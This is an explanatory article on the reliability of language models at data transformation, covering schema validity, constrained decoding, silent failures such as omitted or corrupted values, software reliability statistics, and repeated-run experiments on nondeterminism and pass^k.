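# How reliably language models transform data, and why their failures can look like success

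## Data transformations and what counts as getting one right

A data transformation is a task that turns data into another form, where the input and the instruction together determine what is correct. Converting a price list from dollars to euros at a stated rate qualifies, but writing a poem about the list does not, because many different poems would do. Companies have long written ordinary software for such work, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of it too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) lists extracting structured records from documents among the most common uses of these models.

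Some examples:

- Copying constants into code. A developer supplies a long list of sensor calibration values and wants a Python module that contains them. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, use this case because it leaves almost nothing to work out. The whole task is exact copying.
- Filling a form's fields from a contract: the parties, the start date, the notice period.
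- Turning a question into a database query. In OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a user wants to see the orders from May of last year that did not arrive on time.
- Converting a ledger's currency. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, have models convert a non-profit's accounts to euros, or split them into one file per expense category.
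- Cleaning a table, for instance bringing "4 March 2026", "2026-03-04" and "04.03.26" into one format. The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) files this under data standardization.

A model can do any of these in two ways. In a direct transformation, the model writes the transformed data itself, token by token. In the other, it writes a generated program, which is code or a query that a computer runs to transform the data. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025), another survey, makes the same distinction between methods that generate the new content and a system called DataMorpher, which generates code and then executes it. For the ledger, the model could write out every converted amount itself, or it could write a line of code that multiplies the amount column by the exchange rate and leave the calculation to the computer.

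An error in a direct transformation can affect a single row, while a wrong exchange rate in a program affects every row each time the program runs. In *QUIETT* (2026), a system for restructuring tables, the model writes a plan of operations, such as renaming a column or changing its type, and a deterministic executor carries it out, so randomness enters only when the model writes the plan.

In practice the two routes mix. The calibration module is a program, but the model copies the constants into it one at a time, so the data still go through a direct transformation. A harness is the software around a model that gives it files and tools and passes on its output. Often the harness leaves the choice of route to the model. The harness that Laban and colleagues built, for example, has a tool for writing files and a tool for running code.

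### How a model produces its output

A language model builds text from tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of perhaps tens of thousands of tokens. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes the basic loop. The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The software then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the software picks a special end token.

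Suppose the model has reached the price of a lamp on an invoice and, to use invented numbers, gives the correct token, 46, a probability of 0.95 and the token 64 a probability of 0.05. One run in twenty would then get the price wrong. A setting called temperature changes these odds. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. Here the ratio is 19 to 1. At T = 0.5 it becomes 361 to 1, and the wrong price appears about 0.3% of the time. At T = 2 it falls to about 4.4 to 1, and the wrong price appears about 19% of the time. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. This removes chance from the choice, but if the most probable token is wrong, the software picks it every time.

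A run is one attempt by a model at one task on one input. Runs on the same input can give different results, so there are two ways to count successes. The run-level success rate is the share of all runs that are correct. The all-runs success rate, which some papers call pass^k or "perfect stability rate", is the share of inputs on which all k repeated runs are correct. Suppose a company runs a model five times on each of 100 invoices, and 490 of the 500 runs are correct. The run-level success rate is 98%. The all-runs success rate, with k = 5, is 90% if the ten incorrect runs were on ten different invoices, but 98% if they were all five runs on each of two invoices. Either rate may differ on other invoices, so it matters how closely the test inputs match the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs a system receives in use and how often each kind occurs.

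### Four levels of correctness

Take a small invoice, much like the one in Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who use Claude. A supplier bills for 12 boxes of gloves at 8.50, 3 lamps at 46.00 and 1 delivery at 15.00. The total is 255.00, and there is no purchase order number. The instruction is to turn all of this into JSON, a common notation for data made up of named fields and their values, with one row for each line of the invoice. The right rows are:

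| description | quantity | unit_price |
|---|---|---|
| gloves (box) | 12 | 8.50 |
| lamp | 3 | 46.00 |
| delivery | 1 | 15.00 |

The total field should hold 255.00 and the purchase order field should hold null, JSON's marker for an absent value.

Whoever writes the program that receives this data needs to know which fields to expect. A schema, usually written in the language JSON Schema, lists the fields a document must have and the type of value in each. For the invoice, it would require a numeric total, a purchase order that is either text or null, and a list of rows, each with a text description, a numeric quantity and a numeric unit price.

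The lowest standard is that the output parses or, for a generated program, that it runs. Output that lists the quantity of gloves as "12 boxes" meets this standard because it is valid JSON. But the quantity is text, so a program that multiplies it by a price will crash or produce a meaningless result.

Schema validity is a stricter standard. The output must parse and have the required fields and types, whatever values they hold. "12 boxes" fails where a number is required, but an output that prices the lamps at 64.00 instead of 46.00 passes, because both are numbers. Under IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft of the specification, validation uses no outside input and doesn't look up data elsewhere in the same document. So a validator doesn't check the price against the invoice, or multiply out the rows to check the total. The JSON Schema project's introduction, *What is a schema?*, says that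 a complex data format will likely need a separate phase of semantic checks, probably written in a general-purpose programming language.

Next, every value the output contains has to be right. Checking this takes either a reference answer, meaning a correct output prepared in advance, or a person with the invoice in hand. When neither is available, a round trip can sometimes be used instead, in which the transformation is followed by its inverse and should return the original. The output that lists the lamps at 64.00 fails at this level. An output that only lacks the delivery row passes, since the total and every value in the two remaining rows match the invoice.

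At the highest level, the output is complete and is what the user meant. The output without the delivery row fails because it is incomplete, which anyone can see by counting rows. What the user meant can be much harder to establish. If the user asked for "the items" and wants to load them into a stock system, which shouldn't include delivery charges, the two-row output may be the right one, but there is no way to tell from the invoice. Strictly, a request that vague falls outside the definition of a data transformation, but many real requests are like that.

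| Output for the invoice | Parses | Schema-valid | Every value present is right | Complete and as meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves have the quantity "12 boxes" | yes | no | no | no |
| Lamps cost 64.00 | yes | yes | no | no |
| No delivery row | yes | yes | yes | no |
| All three rows match the invoice | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A query can go wrong in the same way. The schema in OpenAI's example allows one table, seven columns and six comparison operators. If a query uses "less than" where it should use "greater than", it is still valid and runs, but it returns accurate details of real orders that arrived early instead of late ones.

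Researchers often measure value accuracy, the share of individual values that match the known correct ones. Singh and colleagues divide the number of exact matches by the number of values in the reference answer, matching rows by position. The invoice has eleven values: nine in the rows, plus the total and the purchase order. Before the benchmark's penalties for incomplete structure, an output with the wrong lamp price scores 10 out of 11, or 91%. Leaving out the delivery row gives 8 out of 11, or 73%, so the measure does not distinguish missing values from wrong ones. If the gloves row is missing instead, every later row moves up one place, only the total and the purchase order still match, and the score drops to 18%. An invented fourth row at the end does not lower the score, though separate measures in the benchmark detect it.

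### Constrained decoding

To get schema-valid output, developers can ask for it in the prompt, check what comes back, and retry. Constrained decoding instead blocks the tokens that would break the schema before the software samples one. OpenAI's post and Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe essentially the same procedure:

1. Before the run, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what.
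2. The model assigns a probability to every token, as usual.
3. The software works out which tokens keep a valid document within reach. *ChopChop* (2025) defines the test formally: some continuation must exist that completes the text so far into a text satisfying the constraint.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and samples from the rest.
5. It adds the chosen token to the text and returns to step 2. It allows the end token only once the document is complete.

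Willard and Louf give a simple example in which the vocabulary has five tokens, "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1", and the output must be a decimal number. The software blocks "A" at the start. If it then samples ".2", it must also block "." and ".2", because a number cannot have two decimal points, so only "42" and "1" remain.

In the lamp example, the model has written the field name unit_price and gives a probability of 0.76 to the token 46 (the right price), 0.04 to 64 (a wrong one), and 0.20 to a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text such as "46.00 each". The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark and scales the other two probabilities up to 0.95 and 0.05. The price is now certain to be a number, but the right price is still 19 times as likely as the wrong one, because the mask allows both. The constraint raises the chance of the right price from 76%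 to 95%. It also raises the chance of the wrong price from 4% to 5%, so in about 1% of runs, what would have been a visible failure becomes a valid document with the wrong price.

A developer could tighten the constraint by allowing only numbers that occur on the invoice. That would block 64 but would still allow the price of the gloves in the lamp row. A constraint that blocked every wrong value would have to contain the right answer already. OpenAI warned at the launch that the model could still make mistakes inside the values, and researchers have since measured how often output in a valid format contains wrong values.

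Even the guarantee of schema validity has exceptions. Anthropic lists refusals, outputs cut off by the length limit, and fields with a fixed set of choices, where the capitalisation may differ from the schema's. Services also support only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic's service does not enforce minimum and maximum values for numbers, while OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists both as supported. Geng and colleagues therefore distinguish declared coverage, where the software accepts a schema without an error, from true coverage, where it allows exactly the outputs that the schema allows. True coverage is hard to measure because there are infinitely many documents to try.

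### Silent failures

A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error and passes the checks in place. Some papers call it a "corrupt success" or a "silent semantic failure". *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) classifies every output as correct, a silent error, a parse failure or a refusal. Unlike a silent error, a parse failure or a refusal gives the surrounding software something to react to.

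Whether a failure is silent depends on the checks as well as on the output. Schema validation alone accepts the lamps at 64.00. A further check that multiplies out the rows and compares their sum with the total catches the error, because the rows add up to 309.00 and the total is 255.00. The same check catches the missing delivery row, which leaves the rows adding up to 240.00. But if the model has also written 240.00 as the total, the document passes the check, and only a comparison with the invoice reveals the error.

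An omission is a value that the model leaves out, as with the delivery row. A schema catches an omission if the missing value is a required field, but it rarely catches a missing row, because the number of rows varies from invoice to invoice. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes a task that needs two function calls under a schema that requires at least one, so an output with only one call is valid even though the other is missing.

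A corruption is a value that the model changes, such as 46.00 into 64.00. A fabrication is a value with no basis in the source, such as the purchase order number "PO-2051" for an invoice that has none. A badly designed schema can encourage fabrication. OpenAI's service makes every field required, so a developer has to allow null explicitly wherever a value may be absent. If the schema accepts only text for the purchase order, the model can return an empty string or make something up. OpenAI's guide also warns that the model can invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema.

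These categories are hard to tell apart automatically. Laban and colleagues count the elements in a document before and after, attribute any drop to deletion, and attribute the remaining damage to corruption. An output that loses the delivery row and gains an invented "handling" row still has three rows, so this method would record a corruption instead of an omission and a fabrication. The calibration constants may never be counted at all, since a module with 499 of the 500 values still runs and prints a sum.

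## Theory: failure probability in ordinary programs and in language models

People who use software to process data usually can't check every output against a known answer, so they need an estimate of how often the software will be wrong. Engineers have worked on this problem for ordinary programs since the early 1970s, and most of their concepts also apply to language models.

### Ordinary programs

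The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a given time in a given environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds on this definition.

A typical program has a probability of failure even though nothing in it is random. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software doesn't wear out as hardware does, and for each input it gives either a correct or an incorrect answer. The chance comes from the inputs, because the outside world supplies them and nobody knows in advance which ones will arrive.

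Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the usual terms. A failure occurs when the output of a run does not meet the requirements. A fault is the defect in the program that causes it. A program's failure probability is the combined frequency, in the operational profile, of the inputs on which it fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the formula in the form that engineers use for safety systems:

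failure probability = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the frequency of input x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an invoice converter drops minus signs, so it gets every credit note wrong and everything else right. The program fails 0.1% of the time at a company where one document in a thousand is a credit note, and 5% of the time at a company where one in twenty is.

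A user can therefore learn little about how often a program will fail from the number of faults in it. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every fifty years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

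A fault in an ordinary program stays fixed once a programmer repairs it. After the handling of minus signs is corrected, for example, the converter gets every credit note right on every later run. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed, on 11% after the second and on 0.08% after the sixth.

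Debugging improves a program more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. To be sure about a correction, a programmer has to test the program again.

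### Matching the tests to the use

Musa and Ackerman tell testers who want to estimate a failure probability to choose test cases in the proportions of the operational profile. Zhao contrasts this with testing to find faults, where the tester picks hard or suspicious cases. Many public benchmarks for language models are closer to fault-finding, because their tasks are harder than most of what a given user will send.

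A test set that overrepresents hard cases can still give an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use if the tester reweights the results. Suppose 5% of a company's invoices are poor scans, but they make up half of the test set. A system that gets 99% of the clean invoices and 80% of the scans right will score 89.5% on the test. Weighting the two accuracy rates by each type's share of the company's invoices gives 98%.

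The mix of easy and hard questions can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. Zhao gives an example from the evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sends nine easier questions for every harder one should expect about 87% correct answers, compared with about 59% if the proportions are reversed.

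Few users know their profile exactly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to estimate it from a log of past use. The assessor sorts the inputs into groups by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task, and counts the inputs in each group. A rare group may not appear in a short log, so the paper uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each group's share. If m of the M logged inputs fall into a group, its range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that sets how cautious the estimate is. For example, if a log of 50 invoices contains no credit notes and s is 2, the range for credit notes is 0% to 3.8%.

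### What changes with a language model

Because a model samples its output, each input i has a success probability p_i, the share of runs that would be correct if someone repeated the task indefinitely. The failure probability is the average of 1 − p_i over the operational profile. A deterministic program is the special case in which every p_i is 0 or 1.

The failure probability also depends on what counts as the same input, since users can phrase one request in many ways. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an old and small model, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive, but a test with a single standard prompt only measures success with that prompt.

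Ordinary programs that do several things at once can also vary from run to run. Suppose a shop has 12 lamps in stock and two tills each sell one. Each till reads the stock count, subtracts one and writes back the result. If the second till reads the count before the first has written to it, both write 11, when the right count is 10. Whether this happens depends on timing, so the program has a p_i between 0 and 1, just as a model does. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case. They submitted model-written programs to the coding site LeetCode, where identical code can meet the time limit on one submission and miss it on another.

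A developer can make a model repeatable without making it correct. At temperature zero, p_i goes to 0 or 1 on every input, apart from some variation from hardware and serving software. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example with true-or-false questions. If the success probabilities at the usual temperature are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is 50%. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its success probability was above one half and always gets it wrong if that probability was below one half, so the average score is still 50%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead, the score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, but the model now fails on the same quarter of the questions every time.

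The bigger difference is that a model's wrong answer doesn't come from a line of code that someone can correct. A developer can reword the prompt or switch to another model, but this changes p_i for many inputs at once, and some that used to work may stop working. The provider can also change the service without the developer doing anything. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

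Generated programs fall between ordinary programs and language models. The model may write a good converter on one run and a bad one on the next. Once someone has chosen and corrected a converter, though, it is ordinary software, and the corrections last until someone changes the code or asks the model to write a new converter.

### The precision of a measured success rate

Suppose someone tests a system on N inputs drawn at random from the operational profile, runs it R times on each, and reports the share of runs that were correct. To estimate how far this score is likely to be from the true average, Miller and Zhou et al. both split the variance into a part that comes from the choice of inputs and a part that comes from the model's randomness.

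1. A single run on input i scores 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i).
2. Averaging R independent runs on that input divides the variance by R. Across all inputs, the expected value is E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/R.
3. The inputs also differ in difficulty, which adds Var(p_i). More runs don't reduce this part, because every run on an input has the same p_i.
4. Averaging over N independent inputs divides the sum by N.

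The variance of the score is therefore

Var(p_i)/N + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(NR)

and its square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the score typically falls from the true average. More inputs shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second.

Two systems can both be right 90% of the time in different ways. System A has a 0.9 probability of success on every input, while system B always succeeds on 90% of inputs and always fails on the other 10%.

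| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Run-level success rate | 90% | 90% |
| All-runs success rate, five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Var(p_i) | 0 | 0.09 |
| E[p_i(1 − p_i)] | 0.09 | 0 |
| Standard error, 100 inputs with one run each | 3 points | 3 points |
| Standard error, 100 inputs with five runs each | 1.3 points | 3 points |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. For the last row, A's variance is 0.09/500 and B's is 0.09/100.

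With one run per input, nobody can tell the two systems apart. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and propose a measure called outcome consistency, the average of (2p_i − 1)² over all tasks. It is 0.64 for A and 1 for B. The tester must estimate each p_i from a few runs, which makes a system look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, A would score about 0.71 on average.

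When A gets an invoice wrong, a second run gets it right nine times out of ten, and the user can see that the two outputs disagree. If the user takes the majority answer of five runs, A is right at least 99.1% of the time. But if B makes the same mistake on every run, as a model might when it always reads 04.03.26 as 3 April, all five outputs agree and the user has no reason to suspect an error. If B's wrong outputs differ, comparing them will reveal an error, but no number of reruns will produce a correct one. To find B's repeated mistakes, the user needs a check that doesn't rely on B, such as a reference answer or the total printed on the invoice.

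B is in some respects easier to manage, because a user who can work out which inputs fail can send those to a person. A has no such group of inputs. However, B's score depends on who is using it. B will get every invoice wrong for a company whose invoices are all of the failing kind, while A is right 90% of the time for everyone. The difference in the all-runs rates applies only to repeated runs on the same inputs. For five different invoices drawn at random, A and B both have a 59% chance of getting all five right.

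Most real systems lie somewhere between A and B. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each under each of two prompts. They calculated how much of the variance in single runs came from differences between problems, which would be 0% for A and 100% for B. The median was 74%, which is closer to B. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that gained most. The models were writing programs at a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and the split could be different for direct transformations.

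People often mistakenly treat all NR runs as independent. For B, this would give a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 3. Zhou and colleagues found that margins calculated this way were about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about only the 99 problems in the test, the margins were about twice as wide as necessary, because only the second term of the formula applies.

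Reruns help more when comparing two models on the same inputs. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when a researcher subtracts one score from the other, but the models' own randomness doesn't. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that this randomness was usually a larger source of noise than the remaining variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

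The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, so a model that misreads one of them will probably misread the rest. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between related inputs. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In the extreme case where the layout alone decides whether B succeeds, testing ten invoices from each of ten suppliers gives no more information than testing one from each. The standard error is then 9.5 points instead of 3.

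More runs don't reduce the effect of choices that stay the same throughout the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces the noise from the items, the prompt wording and the repetitions, but not the effect of using a single model, temperature or scoring method.

### Long outputs

A long output gives the model many chances to make a mistake. Let N now be the number of values in one output. If the model copies each value correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole output right with probability q^N. At q = 0.999, a list of 1,000 values contains one error on average and is entirely correct about 37% of the time. For a 99% chance of getting the whole list right, the model can make only about one error per 100,000 values. Butler and Finelli use the same formula for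 control software that handles ten or more inputs a second, where a tiny failure probability per input adds up over a flight.

Errors are often not independent, because each token the model writes depends on the ones before it, so one mistake can lead to others. If the model skips a value in a column, for instance, it may put all the following values one row too high. If errors come in bursts of ten and average accuracy is still 99.9%, about 90% of thousand-item lists are perfect, compared with 37% if errors are independent. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how many lists are perfect. With the same 99.9% average, no list is perfect if every list has exactly one error, and 99.9% are perfect if one list in a thousand is entirely wrong.

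q may also change with the length of the list. If a model makes more mistakes towards the end of a long output, a tester who measures q on short lists and raises it to the power of 1,000 will overestimate the probability that the model copies the whole list correctly. It is safer to test lists as long as those the model will have to copy.

The same calculation applies to a series of separate tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. They assume the tasks are independent, which they say is reasonable only if each one starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that works through a folder of files in one long session doesn't meet this condition, because what it did to the first file can affect what it does to the tenth.

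### When a test finds no failures

A system that passes 300 tests out of 300 could still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − f)^300, which is about 5% when f = 1% and lower when f is higher. In statistical terms, the test bounds the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence.

In general, n independent trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/n, because (1 − f)^n is close to e^(−fn) when f is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large n.

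To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials in all.

Repeated runs on the same input may not count as separate trials. Five runs on each of 60 invoices make 300 runs, but with a system like B the last four runs on each invoice add no information, so the bound is 3/60, or 5%. The inputs also have to come from the operational profile, and the tester has to recognise every failure. If the only check is schema validation, 300 passes bound only the rate of schema violations, not the rate of silent failures.

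### Can testing establish very low failure rates?

For some software, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure would be far too high. Civil aircraft designers must keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar failure rate. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time between failures is ten billion hours. A single copy of the system would run for over a million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

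Butler and Finelli considered two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. When they extrapolated for the six programs in Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, they found that finding just the last bug that programmers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

Another way to reduce failures is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone, so versions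 can fail together even if the teams never spoke to each other. The same problem probably limits what a user can learn by comparing the outputs of two language models, since Wang found that similar models tend to do well and badly on the same questions.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior belief about the failure rate using test results. If an observer starts with no particular belief and sees a program run for t hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer who needs even odds of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must be nearly convinced of the program's reliability before the test begins. Littlewood and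 Strigini considered possible grounds for that conviction, including experience with similar products, a good development process and mathematical proof. They concluded that even all of these together would fall short of the strictest requirements.

Engineers drew different lessons from this, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looked back on the debate after 20 years. Some practitioners thought that it makes no sense to put a probability on design faults, and that asking for one wastes money and encourages self-deception. Others took the argument as a defence of existing certification rules, which prescribe good development practices without measuring the resulting failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied to both that the disagreement is about which practices make accidents rarer, which is a question about probability. They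 also denied having claimed, as other writers had reported, that testing can't demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had only shown how much testing it would take to support a given failure rate.

Technical standards also disagree. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics because its drafters had no confidence in the available methods. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though it notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is hard.

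For data transformation, an exception that Butler and Finelli mention is more relevant than their main result. Their estimate of a million years of testing applies to software that receives ten inputs a second. If a system receives one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same level of assurance takes 1.3 years of testing. With one input a month, it takes 16 days. They set this case aside because systems this slow are not usually real-time systems. But a company that processes a few hundred invoices a month is in roughly this position, and it can probably tolerate far more than one failure in a billion.

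Judging the results is the harder part. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. By 2011 computers were fast enough to simulate very long tests, and Littlewood and Strigini said one of the new limits was how far the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right, could be trusted. If a clerk needs two minutes to compare an invoice with the model's output, checking 30,000 invoices takes 1,000 hours. If the clerk also overlooks half of the errors, finding none in 30,000 outputs gives an upper bound on the failure probability of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

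The result of this work also applies only to the system the company tested. Zhao counts the model's weights, system prompt and decoding settings as part of that system, so when the provider replaces the model, the company has to decide how much of its evidence still holds. If the company uses a generated program instead, it can keep the version it tested, and a programmer can read the code or try to prove it correct for every possible input. Littlewood and Strigini caution that proofs can contain mistakes too, and that they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the invoices the company receives.

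## Experiments that run the same task many times

Giving a model the same task several times is the most direct way to find out how much its results vary. Researchers have done this with exam questions, programming problems, customer-service requests and government records, usually with five or ten runs per task.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text on different runs, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

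The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. A model computes each token's score from many such sums, so a different order can shift the scores slightly.

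Thinking Machines found that the routines that run a language model don't normally add up results in whatever order a graphics chip's cores finish. In one test, a chip repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result each time. Engineers had often blamed parallel hardware for differences between runs, because a chip that divides its work among many cores and adds up their results as they finish would add them in a different order from run to run.

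The batch does change between runs. A server processes several users' requests together, and its routines divide up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. When there are only a few, for instance, a routine may split one long sum across several cores to keep them all busy, then add the partial sums. So a user who sends the same prompt twice can get slightly different scores if the server is busier the second time.

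The difference only matters when two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. Once the software picks a different token, the model continues from a different text, and the outputs can diverge further. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but when a model copies an amount from an invoice, the near tie could be between the correct number and a wrong one, such as 46 and 64.

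The company then wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The routines were slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, all now old, ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed. On some sets, a model's best run still scored up to 15 percentage points higher than its worst. Longer outputs tended to vary more, as one would expect if each token is another chance of a near tie. When they ran one of the models on their own hardware, without the usual techniques for serving many requests quickly, it gave the same output every time.

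On a set of logic puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but the full text of its responses was identical for only 37%. Differences in wording that hardly matter to a person reading the answers can matter a great deal to a program that expects the answer in a particular place.

Temperature zero isn't always available anyway. Many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let the user set the temperature.

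### Two ways to count repeated runs

Pass@k is the share of inputs on which at least one of k runs is correct. It is common in code generation research, because a programmer with good tests can generate several programs and keep one that passes. The stricter pass^k is the all-runs success rate. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which an agent deals with simulated customers and changes records in a database.

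If a model has a success probability of p on an input, and the runs are independent, then the chance that at least one of k runs is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all of them are is p^k. With five runs:

| Success probability of one run | At least one of five correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 77.4% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 95.1% |

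For a whole test set, both measures are averages over the inputs. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of inputs that the model can ever get right, and pass^k falls towards the share that it always gets right.

Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on the same 100 college mathematics questions at temperature zero, and its answers still varied between runs. Its median score was 69%. At least one run was right on 88 questions, but all ten were right on only 44. The model gave the same answer in all ten runs on 50 questions, so on six of those it gave the same wrong answer every time.

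For data transformation, pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct output. A company with five versions of an invoice record gains little from knowing that one of them is probably right if it can't tell which.

### Programming problems

Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, compared run-level and all-runs success rates on programming problems. They took the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the solutions in training. Sixteen models wrote a Python program for each problem, five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a shorter one, which makes 16,000 programs. The temperature was 0.3 for nearly all of them. LeetCode then ran each program on its own tests and accepted or rejected it. (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which shares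 some of its authors, seems to analyse the same runs with one problem left out.)

Every model had a lower all-runs success rate than run-level success rate, as it must unless it gets each problem either always right or always wrong. The gap ranged from 2.4 to 17.8 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Model and prompt | Run-level success | All five runs correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
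| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 86.2% | 75% | 11.2 |
| o4-mini, short | 85.6% | 69% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, detailed | 53.8% | 36% | 17.8 |
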